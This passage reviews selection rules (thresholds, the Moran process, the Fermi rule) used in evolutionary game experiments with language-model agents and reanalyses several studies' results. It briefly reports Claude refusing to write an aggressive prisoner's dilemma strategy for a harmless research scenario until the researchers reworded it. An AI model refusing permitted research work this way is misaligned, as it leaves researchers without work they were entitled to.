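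Longer games weaken this effect. If the gambler's score is its average over 100 independent plays, the standard deviation falls from 60 to 6, and both lines are more than three standard deviations from its mean. The gambler will then almost always score above the first line and below the second, as the steady agent does. Checking balances during play strengthens the effect, because an agent that would have recovered by the end can go bankrupt before then.

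Variance does not automatically help cooperators. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma where everyone meets the same mix of partners, a defector is at least as likely as a cooperator to score above any fixed line, because defecting pays more against either kind of partner. The line can favour cooperators only if the two types meet different partners or some other source of luck affects them differently.

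On a grid, agents meet different partners. Suppose each agent plays its four neighbours. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns 12, a defector surrounded by defectors earns 4, and a defector with one cooperating neighbour earns 8. A line at 5 removes defectors that have no cooperating neighbours left to exploit.

In *Truncation selection and diffusion on lattices* (2017), Morsky and Bauch studied thresholds on a grid of 50 by 50 players, running the simulation 50 times. Raising the threshold at first reduced cooperation. Raising it further increased cooperation up to a best value, above which the whole population went extinct. They explain this pattern through the variance of payoffs.

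One study compared the fixed threshold with the Fermi rule, in which players copy higher-earning neighbours with a probability that depends on the payoff gap, and with a rule that lets only the top few neighbours reproduce. Under the latter rule, some limits on how many neighbours could reproduce reduced cooperation in the hawk-dove game but increased it in the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. Designers therefore cannot assume that harsher selection always helps or always harms cooperation.

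### A hunter-gatherer simulation

In *Why Are We Moral?* (Ziheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents live in a text-based hunter-gatherer society and starve to death when their health points reach zero. They also die of old age at 20, whatever their health.

Agents start with 20 health points and can have up to 40. They gradually lose points and regain them by collecting plants, which is safe, or by hunting, which is risky. They can also send messages, give health points away, fight, or rob each other. An agent loses 1 point when it attacks. Under the published formula and settings, a robbery between equally strong agents succeeds 60% of the time.

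To reproduce, an agent must be at least 4 years old and have 12 health points. Reproduction costs the parent 10 points, and the child starts with only 3. The child inherits its parent's moral disposition exactly, without mutation. The prompts define four dispositions:

- *Universal* agents care about everyone and seldom use violence.
- *Reciprocal* agents help those who share their concern for others, and may retaliate.
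- *Kin-focused* agents help only their family and may rob or kill outsiders.
- *Selfish* agents try to live long and have many children, but never help anyone, including those children.

Each standard run started with two agents of each disposition and lasted 80 steps. Ziheng and colleagues counted the runs in which each disposition still had at least one living member at the end:

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish | Everyone extinct |
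|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Scarce resources | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Less communication | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden dispositions | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that selection strongly disfavours selfishness and that universal and reciprocal morality have the most stable outcomes. Selfish agents survived in the fewest runs overall, four of 20, compared with 12 for universal agents. But they survived as often as reciprocal agents in the baseline, and more often than kin-focused ones when resources or communication were scarce. Most settings had only four runs, so one different outcome would change several of these comparisons.

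Moral judgement in the simulation also takes time and messages, because an agent that helps selectively must work out who deserves help, and it can get this wrong. Universal agents mostly avoid this work, and they survived in all four runs where dispositions were hidden. Reciprocal agents did best when resources were scarce and they could see who was selfish. In one such run, a reciprocal agent proposed in the first step that the others eliminate both selfish agents, and both were dead by step 15 without having had a child. One of the selfish agents had helped by repeatedly attacking the other, which it regarded as its most dangerous competitor.

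Cutting communication from two rounds to one before each action made it harder to organise a hunt. Reciprocal agents coped by cooperating in pairs. In an earlier version of the paper, which used GPT-4.1-mini instead of GPT-5-mini, selfish agents took over in this setting because the others spent too long negotiating. Reproduction used up the same amount of resources in both versions, so the choice of model may matter a lot, although the earlier result came from an illustrative run.

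Most of the robustness checks concern whether agents act according to their assigned dispositions. Ziheng and colleagues had GPT-5 infer dispositions from behaviour in eight runs each with GPT-5-mini, Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. Its judgements matched the assigned disposition 80% to 92% of the time on average, depending on the model and disposition. This is good evidence that the prompts work, but not that the same dispositions win with every model. The researchers also varied the prompts and the agents' architecture. Four larger runs, with 16 starting agents, did test survival, and kin-focused agents were again the most frequent survivors, in two of the four.

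### How much depends on the rules for birth and death

The rule for newborns puts selfish agents at a disadvantage before they meet any other agent. Ziheng and colleagues say that a child with so few health points cannot become self-sufficient without help, usually from a parent, and the selfish prompt forbids that help. They compare selfish agents to fish and other species that have many young and leave them to fend for themselves. That strategy works only if producing each offspring takes little from the parent, but here a parent loses 10 points per child, half of what a founder starts with, and 7 of those points disappear.

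Because lifespan is limited, each generation faces the problem again. Founders start at age 10 and die by about step 10, so a family needs at least four successive births to reach step 80. If each parent has one child, and each child has a 90% chance of living long enough to reproduce or reach the end, the family has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of lasting to step 80. If each child's chance is 50%, the family's chance is 6%. More children would improve these odds, but agents rarely reproduced more than twice outside the baseline.

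The selfish disposition also combines refusing to help outsiders with abandoning one's children. Kin-focused agents largely refuse to help outsiders too, but they don't abandon their children, and they were the most successful type in the baseline. This suggests that abandoning children partly explains why selfish agents did poorly there.

Kin-focused agents died out in every run with scarce resources or less communication, which suggests that help from outside the family also mattered. In one of those runs, however, a parent and child died because of the birth rule, without any attack from outside. Reproducing reduced the parent from 15 points to 5. It then gave 2 points to its child and starved, and the child died afterward.

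Exclusion from hunts also hurt selfish agents, particularly when dispositions were hidden and others had to judge them by their behaviour. Exclusion should matter less if an agent can hunt alone. Ziheng and colleagues say a hunt takes four hunters, but in their published settings one successful attack does 6 points of damage and the average prey has 5 points of health. A separate "difficulty" setting, which they describe only as a scaling factor, may explain the difference.

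The results support only the narrower conclusion that agents that help neither their children nor anyone else rarely last in a world where newborns need help. To test the effect of selfishness itself, a designer could give children all 10 points that their parents give up, or reduce the number of points parents give up for each child, while leaving the prompts unchanged. If selfish families still died out, that would be much stronger evidence against selfishness.

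## Copying agents in proportion to payoff

Proportional copying depends on the size of an agent's score, not just its rank or whether it passes a threshold. Most language-model experiments that use this rule run it as a Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran published in 1958 as a model of genes in a small population.

### One step of the process

1. Each agent plays every other agent, and the program adds up its payoffs.
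2. The program picks one agent to copy. Each agent's chance is its share of the population's total payoff.
3. It picks one agent to remove, with the same chance for everyone.
4. The copy takes the empty place.

The cycle repeats until every agent carries the same trait.

Payoff affects only which agent is copied. The program is as likely to remove the best agent as the worst. Many steps leave the mix of types unchanged because the copied agent and the removed agent are of the same type. If 4 of 12 agents are aggressive and all agents score the same, the number of aggressive agents rises in 22% of steps, falls in 22% and stays the same in 56%.

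Agents make no decisions in the Moran process. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) compares this to offspring being unable to choose their parents, and notes that a trait that gives one player a high payoff may give a low payoff to the player that inherits it. The Moran process is therefore a better model of a market in which new agents replace old ones than of one in which users compare the options and switch.

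### The chance of taking over

Without selection, each agent is equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole final population. A type that starts with *i* of *n* agents therefore takes over with probability *i*/*n*, which is the neutral benchmark. In a population of 12, it is 8.3% for a type that starts with one agent, 33% for four and 67% for eight.

Now suppose that a type always has *r* times the fitness of the other type. Its chance of reaching fixation is

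(1 − 1/rⁱ) / (1 − 1/rⁿ)

When agents are copied in proportion to payoff, a single agent with a 10% fitness advantage takes over a population of 12 about 13% of the time, and one with double the fitness does so half the time. Truncation selection that keeps the top half would spread either agent to all 12 places in four generations.

In most games, the advantage changes as the type becomes more common. Let γⱼ be the other type's fitness divided by this type's fitness when this type has *j* agents. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive the chance for a single agent:

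φ₁ = 1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γₙ₋₁)

For a type that starts with *i* agents, the numerator is the sum of the first *i* terms of the denominator. When γⱼ is above 1, the type is more likely to lose an agent than to gain one.

The one-third law is a shortcut for games in which each type does better when it is common. Let *x\** be the share of newcomers at which both types earn the same. If *x\** is below one third, selection raises a single newcomer's chance of taking over above the neutral 1/*n*. This is because the newcomer's type meets its own kind about a third of the time on average during an invasion.

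In games of ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each and two always-defect players earn 10 each. When the two types meet, tit-for-tat earns 9 and always-defect earns 14. The two strategies earn the same on average when 6% of the population plays tit-for-tat. Under the replicator equation, tit-for-tat dies out from any lower share. In a large but finite population under weak selection, however, a single tit-for-tat player has a better chance of taking over than it would if payoffs had no effect, because luck can raise tit-for-tat's share above 6%.

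*Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* notes that the law holds only for weak selection and large populations, with the limits applied in that order. The law also assumes a single newcomer, and language-model experiments rarely start with one. *Fixation probabilities and hitting times for low levels of frequency-dependent selection* (2018) extends the law to a type with starting share *x*. Selection helps that type if it has the higher fitness when its share is (1 + *x*)/3. For a type that starts with a third of the places, that share is about 44%.

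### Three attitudes in the prisoner's dilemma

Willis and colleagues (2025) applied the Moran process to language-model agents. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude in ordinary language, and ChatGPT-4o turned all of them into Python functions. The researchers checked the code by hand and fixed bugs where the intention was clear.

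The researchers used three styles of prompt. *Default* described the game and asked for a strategy. *Refine* had the model criticise its first answer and rewrite it. *Prose* described a real-world situation with the same incentives, such as a trade negotiation, and only later asked the model to adapt its plan to the game. One early scenario was about academics who could share findings or hide them from a colleague. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it, so the researchers moved the story to commercial engineering.

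Each agent in the population carries only an attitude, and before each match of 1,000 rounds it draws one of the 25 strategies written under that attitude. Willis and colleagues wanted to measure the typical effect of a prompt, so they chose this design to prevent selection among strategies with the same attitude. An unusually effective aggressive strategy therefore cannot spread on its own, because its success counts towards all 25.

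Each condition had 100 runs with 12 agents each. Half the conditions started with four agents of each attitude, and half with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral. In the noisy conditions, each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended all aggressive, all cooperative and all neutral, in that order.

| Model and prompt | 4:4:4 | 8:2:2 | 4:4:4, noise | 8:2:2, noise |
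|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neutral benchmark* | 33 / 33 / 33 | 67 / 17 / 17 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 67 / 17 / 17 |
| ChatGPT-4o, Default | 14 / 53 / 33 | 66 / 19 / 17 | 16 / 42 / 42 | 59 / 20 / 21 |
| ChatGPT-4o, Refine | 19 / 48 / 33 | 49 / 30 / 21 | 28 / 38 / 34 | 63 / 19 / 18 |
| ChatGPT-4o, Prose | 13 / 38 / 49 | 35 / 27 / 38 | 23 / 41 / 36 | 60 / 18 / 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | 4 / 49 / 47 | 36 / 24 / 40 | 15 / 37 / 48 | 41 / 20 / 39 |
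| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Refine | 16 / 51 / 33 | 50 / 22 / 28 | 37 / 34 / 29 | 60 / 18 / 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Prose | 14 / 42 / 44 | 41 / 30 / 29 | 17 / 33 / 50 | 61 / 26 / 13 |

(The entry 66 / 19 / 17 adds up to 102, so at least one of its figures must be slightly wrong.)

With 100 runs, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points at either 33% or 67%. Chance alone would therefore usually produce aggressive outcomes in 24% to 43% of runs from the balanced start and in 57% to 76% of runs from the aggressive start.

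Without noise, the aggressive attitude clearly did worse than chance in 11 of the 12 conditions. The exception was ChatGPT-4o with the Default prompt and an aggressive majority. With noise, the aggressive attitude clearly did worse in only five of the 12: four with a balanced start, and Claude with the Default prompt starting from 8:2:2. The other five noisy runs from 8:2:2 averaged 61%. Pooled, they were about three standard errors below the 67% expected by chance, so aggression was probably at a slight disadvantage there too.

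The split between cooperative and neutral outcomes means much less. ChatGPT-4o's Default populations ended cooperative in 53 runs and neutral in 33, but the two attitudes earned almost identical payoffs and cooperated with each other in at least 99% of rounds. Which attitude takes over is therefore close to random, and the resulting populations are equally cooperative.

### Working the result out from the payoffs

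These are the average payoffs per round for ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies without noise:

| | Against cooperative | Against neutral | Against aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | 3.00 | 2.99 | 1.55 |
| **Neutral** | 2.99 | 2.99 | 1.55 |
| **Aggressive** | 2.09 | 2.26 | 1.81 |

From a 4:4:4 start, an aggressive agent meets three other aggressive agents, four cooperative and four neutral. Its expected total is

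3 × 1.81 + 4 × 2.09 + 4 × 2.26 = 22.8

A cooperative agent has an expected payoff of 27.2 and a neutral one 27.1. The program therefore copies an aggressive agent about 30% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The difference is small, but it applies at every step and grows as aggressive agents become rarer.

When a run starts with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents, the expected total payoff is about 21.4 for each type. Aggressive agents do badly against everyone, but cooperative and neutral agents now have few partners with whom they can earn 3. Selection therefore favours no type at this mix, which is consistent with 66% of runs ending aggressive. Willis and colleagues drew the same conclusion because 66% is close to the aggressive agents' starting share of two-thirds. They expected aggression to gain an advantage if the non-aggressive minority were any smaller.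 The payoffs support this, since with ten aggressive agents the expected total is 20.6 for each of them and 18.5 for each of the other two.

Scores start equal but diverge as the mix of agents changes, so the run as a whole is not neutral. The non-aggressive agents' lead grows to 7.6 points if they spread until one aggressive agent remains, but they never trail by more than 3.2 points if they decline. Treating cooperative and neutral agents as one type, the fixation formula gives aggression a 61% chance of taking over from 8:2:2 and a 21% chance from 4:4:4. The reported figures, 66% and 14%, are both within two standard errors of these. A hundred runs are too few to distinguish 61% from the 67% expected under neutral selection.

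For Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the Default prompt, the same calculation gives 5% from the balanced start and 36% from the aggressive one, and the runs produced 4% and 36%. So once the payoff table is known, the Moran runs add little information and introduce sampling error. A designer with two types of agent can use the formula instead of the runs and spend the computing time on better estimates of the payoffs.

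### Adding a constant to every payoff

Suppose the game paid every agent 10 extra points per round. The totals from a 4:4:4 start would become 132.8, 137.2 and 137.1. The aggressive share of copies would rise from 29.6% to 32.6%, and the chance of an aggressive takeover would rise from 21% to 31%, close to the neutral 33%.

A large constant therefore amounts to weak selection. Traulsen and Hauert build the constant into the rule by defining fitness as

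f = 1 − w + wπ

where π is the payoff and *w* is the strength of selection. At *w* = 0 payoffs have no effect, and at *w* = 1 fitness equals payoff. Willis and colleagues used the payoff total itself, which corresponds to *w* = 1. The strength of selection in their runs thus depends on the convention that the prisoner's dilemma pays 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Adding a constant to every payoff can change which type selection favours. With ChatGPT-4o's payoffs, aggressive and non-aggressive agents in a very large population would earn the same when 24% are non-aggressive. This is below one third, so the one-third law, which assumes weak selection, predicts that selection helps a single non-aggressive agent take over. In a population of 12 with the original payoffs, that agent's chance of taking over is 8.0%, slightly below the 8.3% expected without selection. Adding 10 points to every payoff weakens selection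 enough for the law to apply, and the chance rises to 8.4%.

In some games, a donor who gives and gets nothing back has a negative payoff, which cannot serve as a probability. The designer then has to add a constant to every payoff, and the size of that constant sets the strength of selection. An alternative is to make fitness an exponential function of payoff, *f* = exp(*w*π). Only the difference between two payoffs then matters, so any added constant cancels out. However, the units of payoff now matter, because doubling every payoff doubles the strength of selection, whereas in the plain Moran process it changes nothing.

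### Why noise raises the number of aggressive outcomes

Willis and colleagues found that aggressive takeovers were more common with noise in 11 of their 12 comparisons. Their explanation is that noise can disguise aggression. When moves can flip by accident, a defection after a run of cooperation might be a mistake rather than an attempt to exploit the other player, so retaliating is harder to justify.

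That may be true, but their payoffs suggest a simpler explanation. With noise, aggressive strategies did worse than the other two against every kind of opponent, for both models and all three prompts, but the other strategies also did badly. With the Refine prompt, Claude's cooperative strategies earned 2.86 per round against each other without noise and only 2.05 with it. Starting from four agents of each type, the expected total payoffs with noise are 22.4 for aggressive agents, 22.6 for cooperative and 23.3 for neutral. The program therefore copies an aggressive agent 32.7% of the time, compared with 29.4% without noise.

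Noise, like a constant, shrank the relative differences between scores here, and outcomes moved towards the neutral benchmark. None of the noisy conditions in this study produced significantly more aggressive outcomes than the benchmark. A result of 60% aggressive outcomes from an 8:2:2 start is not evidence of selection for aggression, because chance alone would have given 67%.

### Newer models

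Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and raised the number of runs to 500 per condition, which reduces the standard error around the neutral benchmark to 2.1 percentage points. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) then tested the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. The table shows the lowest and highest percentages of aggressive outcomes across the models and prompts in each study.

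| Models | 4:4:4 | 8:2:2 | 4:4:4, noise | 8:2:2, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neutral benchmark* | 33 | 67 | 33 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4–19 | 35–66 | 15–37 | 41–63 |
| Four newer Western models | 2–27 | 12–65 | 14–40 | 52–77 |
| Four Chinese models | 1–23 | 17–70 | 25–44 | 55–80 |

Without noise, the results support the original finding. Every balanced condition ended aggressive less often than chance, and no condition with an aggressive majority ended aggressive significantly more than 67% of the time.

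The formula again accounts for most of the result. Qwen3-Max's aggressive Default strategies never cooperated, so they earned about 1 per round against everyone, while the model's other strategies earned 3 with each other. The formula predicts a 1% chance for aggression from 4:4:4 and 20% from 8:2:2, and the runs produced 1% and 19%.

The newer results with noise differ in kind from the older ones. Across both extensions, aggression exceeded its starting share by five points or more in 13 of the 48 noisy conditions. Weaker selection mostly moves outcomes towards the benchmark and may move them slightly past it, as the added constant did above, but gaps this large suggest that aggressive strategies had a real advantage in those games. For example, with Qwen3-Max, the Default prompt and an 8:2:2 start, aggressive outcomes rose from 19% without noise to 77% with it.

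Zúñiga Bolívar's headline measure, which counts how often "cooperative" was the most common outcome, is less informative. For the Western models, this happened in ten of 12 balanced, noiseless conditions, but the gap between cooperative and neutral was clearly larger than sampling error in only three of the 12. For the Chinese models, it happened in six of 12. When Zúñiga Bolívar had a different model translate eight of each set's 75 strategies into code, the Chinese models' count rose to nine, while the share of aggressive outcomes changed by no more than four points. The aggressive share is more robust and more relevant to whether cooperation survives.

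That check tested whether the choice of translator had affected the results. In the first study, each company's model had translated its own strategies, which made it hard to separate a model's strategic choices from its skill at coding. The second study instead used GPT-5.4 Mini as the translator for all four Chinese models. Willis and colleagues had used ChatGPT-4o as the translator for both of their models in the original experiment, although *Not a Monolith* describes that experiment as having the same flaw.

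With the Default prompt and a balanced start, the Chinese models ranged from 1% aggressive outcomes for Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that cooperative disposition is set at the level of the laboratory. Changing the prompt often had a larger effect, which counts against this view. Kimi K2.5 went from 2% aggressive outcomes with Default to 18% with Prose, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 2% to 24%.

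Each combination of model and prompt has only one set of 75 strategies. The 500 runs precisely measure random variation in the Moran process, but not how much the result would change if the model wrote another 75 strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges this and limits the conclusions to the strategies tested. Comparing models properly would require several independent sets from each, even if that meant far fewer runs per set.

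### Sharing out places by formula

Payne and Alloui-Cros also tied copying to payoff, but they calculated the next population directly instead of drawing agents at random. In most of their tournaments, 12 strategies started with two places each. Ten were classic strategies and two were language models, one from Google and one from OpenAI, which chose each move as they played. A tournament had five phases, and between phases each strategy's places changed according to

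next places = current places × (its average score per move / the average over all strategies)²

Squaring strengthens selection, so a strategy that scores 10% above average gets 21% more places than one with an average score. The program then rounded each strategy's places to a whole number. If this produced too many agents, it removed the extras from the lowest-scoring strategy, and if it produced too few, it gave the spare places to the highest-scoring one.

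The tournaments differed mainly in the chance that a match ended after each round. The table shows how many places strategies held in the fifth phase.

| Tournament | Largest at the end | Gemini | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% chance of ending | Win-stay, lose-shift 6; grim trigger 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Older models, 25% | Tit-for-tat 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Newer models, 10% | Bayesian 7 | 2 | 3 |
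| Newer models, 25% | No change | 2 | 2 |
| Newer models, 75% | Gemini 16; suspicious tit-for-tat 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Newer models, 10%, random player put back | Bayesian 4; generous tit-for-tat 4 | 3 | 2 |

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for the rest of the match. The Bayesian player estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and picks the best reply. The "newer" models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, so the results come from models that are now well out of date.

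The population changed most when matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, which makes the game nearly a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Gemini cooperated in 2% of its moves and OpenAI's model in 96%. OpenAI's model had disappeared by the third phase, and by the fourth only Gemini and suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection, remained. Payne and Alloui-Cros find it intriguing that the two models' average scores were so close, at 2.21 and 2.17. But OpenAI's average covers only the first two phases, when there were still cooperators to play with, while Gemini's also includes the later phases, when it mostly met other defectors.

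A seventh tournament had a population of 20, with four each of Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini, OpenAI's model, the Bayesian player and the random player. Gemini and the Bayesian player finished with six places each, Claude with five and OpenAI's model with three. All three language models cooperated in more than 92% of moves, so a less cooperative model can gain places even in a population that almost always cooperates.

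The rounding matters more than the squaring. A strategy with two places keeps exactly two unless it scores at least 12% or so above average, which earns it a third, or more than 13% below, which loses it one. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe a 25% chance of ending as an "equilibrium sweet spot" because the newer models' population never changed, but the lack of change shows only that every strategy scored within the range that rounding ignores. With 240 places instead of 24, scoring 2% above or below average would have been enough for some strategies to gain or lose a place.

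Rounding also favours strategies that are already common. A strategy with seven places needs to score only 3.5% above average to gain another. The spare places help the leader too. For example, two strategies lost one place each after the first phase of the newer models' 10% tournament, and the Bayesian player went from two places to four.

The allocation involves no random draw, so the neutral benchmark of the Moran process does not apply. Chance still affects the results through the length of matches, the random player and variation in the language models' behavior. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, so if one model ends with three places and another with two, that is not good evidence that the first is better at surviving.

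### When a lost attitude cannot return

None of the Moran experiments above allowed mutation, so an attitude that died out could not return. In one illustrative run from an 8:2:2 start, the neutral agents disappeared first and the population was entirely aggressive after 29 steps. An attitude held by two of 12 agents has a five in six chance of dying out even when it earns the same payoff as the others.

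Every run must also end with a single attitude, whatever the game. Traulsen and Hauert note that this happens even where the replicator equation predicts a stable mixture, although the time it takes grows exponentially with population size. With only 12 agents that time can be short, so a game in which two attitudes should coexist may look like one in which either can take over.

Above all, the results depend on the starting mix. With ChatGPT-4o's Default payoffs, a single non-aggressive agent has an 8.0% chance of taking over an aggressive population, and a single aggressive agent has a 3.4% chance of taking over a non-aggressive one. If mutations were rare and equally common in both directions, the population would be non-aggressive about 70% of the time in the long run, wherever it began. Without mutation, the same payoffs give non-aggressive agents a 79% chance of taking over from one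 start and 39% from the other. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found a similar dependence with the replicator equation. In their prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive ones were both stable.

An all-cooperative final population must therefore be tested separately for whether newcomers could invade it. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, calculated fixation probabilities for every pair among 164 prisoner's dilemma strategies and found that the best invaders were not the best at resisting invasion. The best invaders had been trained to maximise total payoff, while the best resisters used a "handshake", a pattern of opening moves by which a strategy recognises its own copies.

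Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament with the random player only partly tests this. The program kept reintroducing the same weak player, but three other strategies died out and were never reintroduced to compete against the population that had replaced them.

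## Letting agents copy better-paid peers

Under the pairwise comparison (Fermi) rule, agents keep their places in the population and change what they carry. After a round of play, an agent looks at one randomly chosen peer and either takes over that peer's inherited trait or keeps its own. If the agent earned πᵢ and the peer earned πⱼ, the chance of copying is

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

where β is the selection strength. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the formula gives these chances of copying a better-paid peer:

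| Payoff gap | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.506 | 0.525 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

An agent copies an equally paid peer half the time, and it sometimes copies a worse-paid one. With a payoff gap of 0.1 and β = 1, it copies a better-paid peer with probability 0.525 and a worse-paid one with probability 0.475. Most copying is therefore random, and selection comes only from the 0.05 difference between these probabilities.

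That difference adds up over time. Suppose all agents update together in a large population, and one type, with share *p*, always earns the same amount more than the other. Its next share is

p′ = p + p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

With a gap of 0.1 and β = 1, a better-paid type that holds half the population grows to 51.2% in one generation, whereas truncation at one half would take it to 100%. Growing from 1% to 99% takes the better-paid type about 180 generations at β = 1 and about 47 at β = 4. When gaps are small, 2q − 1 is close to β/2 times the gap, so the population follows the same path as under the replicator equation, at a speed set by β.

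A value of β that has little effect on a single comparison can also produce strong selection in a large population. If agents update one at a time, the fixation formula for the Moran process applies, with *r* equal to exp(β × gap). At β = 1, a single agent with a constant advantage of 0.1 takes over a population of 12 about 14% of the time, compared with 8% for an agent with no advantage. In a population of 512, the figures are 9.5% and 0.2%.

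### Why β means nothing without the payoff scale

As with exponential fitness in the Moran process, adding a constant to every payoff has no effect here, but scaling the payoffs does. Multiplying them all by λ changes the exponent to −βλ(πⱼ − πᵢ), so only the product βλ matters.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, calculated how much the size of the payoffs can matter. They modelled a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. The population had 100 agents, β was 0.1, and each move had a 5% chance of being flipped. With payoffs at one hundredth of their normal size, always-defect made up 27% of the population in the long run, close to the 25% expected if payoffs had no effect. It made up 61% at normal size, 97% at ten times normal size, and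 almost 100% at a hundred times. Under the replicator equation, by contrast, the population follows the same path at every scale, only at a different speed.

The direction of the effect can also depend on the payoff scale. When moves never went wrong, the always-defect share fell from 32% with payoffs at a tenth of normal size to 27% at twice normal size, then rose towards 100% as payoffs increased further. Without such errors, tit-for-tat loses only one round to a defector, so somewhat stronger selection helps it against defectors. A designer who tried only those two scales could conclude that stronger selection favours cooperation.

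Very large payoffs also cause numerical errors. With payoffs a hundred times their normal size, double-precision arithmetic rounded the chances of takeover to exactly 0 or 1 and gave the wrong long-run distribution without warning. Han and colleagues had to use 200 decimal digits of precision instead.

The value β = 1 is common in work on language models, but it stands for very different strengths of selection:

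| Study | Largest possible gap | Chance of copying when the gap is 5% of that |
|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues (2026) | 1 | 0.51 |
| Pires and colleagues | 6, if giving costs 1 | 0.57 |
| Huynh and colleagues | 40 | 0.88 |

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to a population of simple donor-game strategies whose reputations depend on a language model's judgements. Each gift gives the recipient five times what the donor gives up. In the collective-risk game of Huynh and colleagues, agents start with 40 units, and β = 1 applies to each unit of difference in payoff. In a successful group, an agent that contributed 20 units would therefore have an 88% chance of copying one that contributed 18. If payoffs were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the chance would be 51%.

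The length of the game can change selection strength in the same way. If the score is a total, playing twice as many rounds roughly doubles the gaps. Notation is also inconsistent, since some work divides the gap by a noise level *k* instead of multiplying it by β. *Involution game with migration and spatial heterogeneity of social resources* (2026) calls *k* the selection intensity, although raising it weakens selection. A paper that uses the Fermi rule should therefore give either the range of payoffs along with β or the copying probability for a typical gap.

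The size of the payoffs also affects how language-model agents play. Han and colleagues had five models play the same prisoner's dilemma at ten payoff scales. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% of its moves at the smallest scale and 91% at twice the normal scale, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 37% and 45%. When every payoff was 1 or less, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. Changing the payoff units in a simulation where the models play would therefore change both behaviour and selection. To change selection alone, the designer can keep the payoffs in the prompt fixed and rescale only the scores that go into the copying formula.

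### Five hundred and twelve users

The largest test of the rule with language-model strategies is the 2026 simulation by Willis and colleagues, in which 512 users each run an AI assistant. Each user chooses one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, Collective or Selfish. Users can tell each other which model and attitude they use and how well they are doing, but not what strategy their assistant follows, which they probably don't know.

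The models wrote all the strategies in advance, first in ordinary language and then as code. Each model produced 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games, or 9,216 in total. To avoid depending on one word, the prompts used four synonyms for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for Collective. Players are anonymous and see only how many others cooperated in earlier rounds. A game lasts 20 rounds:

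- In the *public goods game*, each player keeps 1 unit or contributes it. The program doubles the contributions and divides them equally among everyone.
- In the *collective-risk game*, everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes. Anyone who doesn't contribute keeps 1 unit either way.
- In the *common-pool game*, players harvest a shared stock, and a cooperator takes half as much as a defector. A full stock recovers completely if everyone cooperates, but disappears for good if everyone defects.

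In each generation, users play four games in random groups of 4 or 64. The program rescales their total payoffs to a 0–1 range. Every user then compares payoffs with one other user and copies that user's model and attitude with the Fermi probability. The model and the attitude each have a 0.25% chance of changing at random, which makes about 2.6 changes per generation across the population. Any user whose model or attitude has changed draws a new strategy from the matching set, so selection again acts on the labels rather than on individual strategies.

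Willis and colleagues ran each condition 100 times for 2,000 generations and averaged the results over the last 100 generations. Their main results use β = 1, and they repeated the experiment with β = 0.25 and β = 4. The table gives the percentage of users with the Collective attitude, and total welfare on a scale from 0% (the worst possible outcome) to 100% (the best). The standard errors are 2 percentage points or less.

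| | Groups of 4: β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 | Groups of 64: β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods: Collective | 53 | 40 | 18 | 23 | 11 | 4 |
| Public goods: welfare | 71 | 65 | 49 | 19 | 4 | 1 |
| Collective risk: Collective | 26 | 18 | 24 | 24 | 9 | 3 |
| Collective risk: welfare | 67 | 57 | 56 | 26 | 23 | 24 |
| Common pool: Collective | 61 | 56 | 12 | 36 | 19 | 6 |
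| Common pool: welfare | 83 | 91 | 94 | 24 | 15 | 8 |

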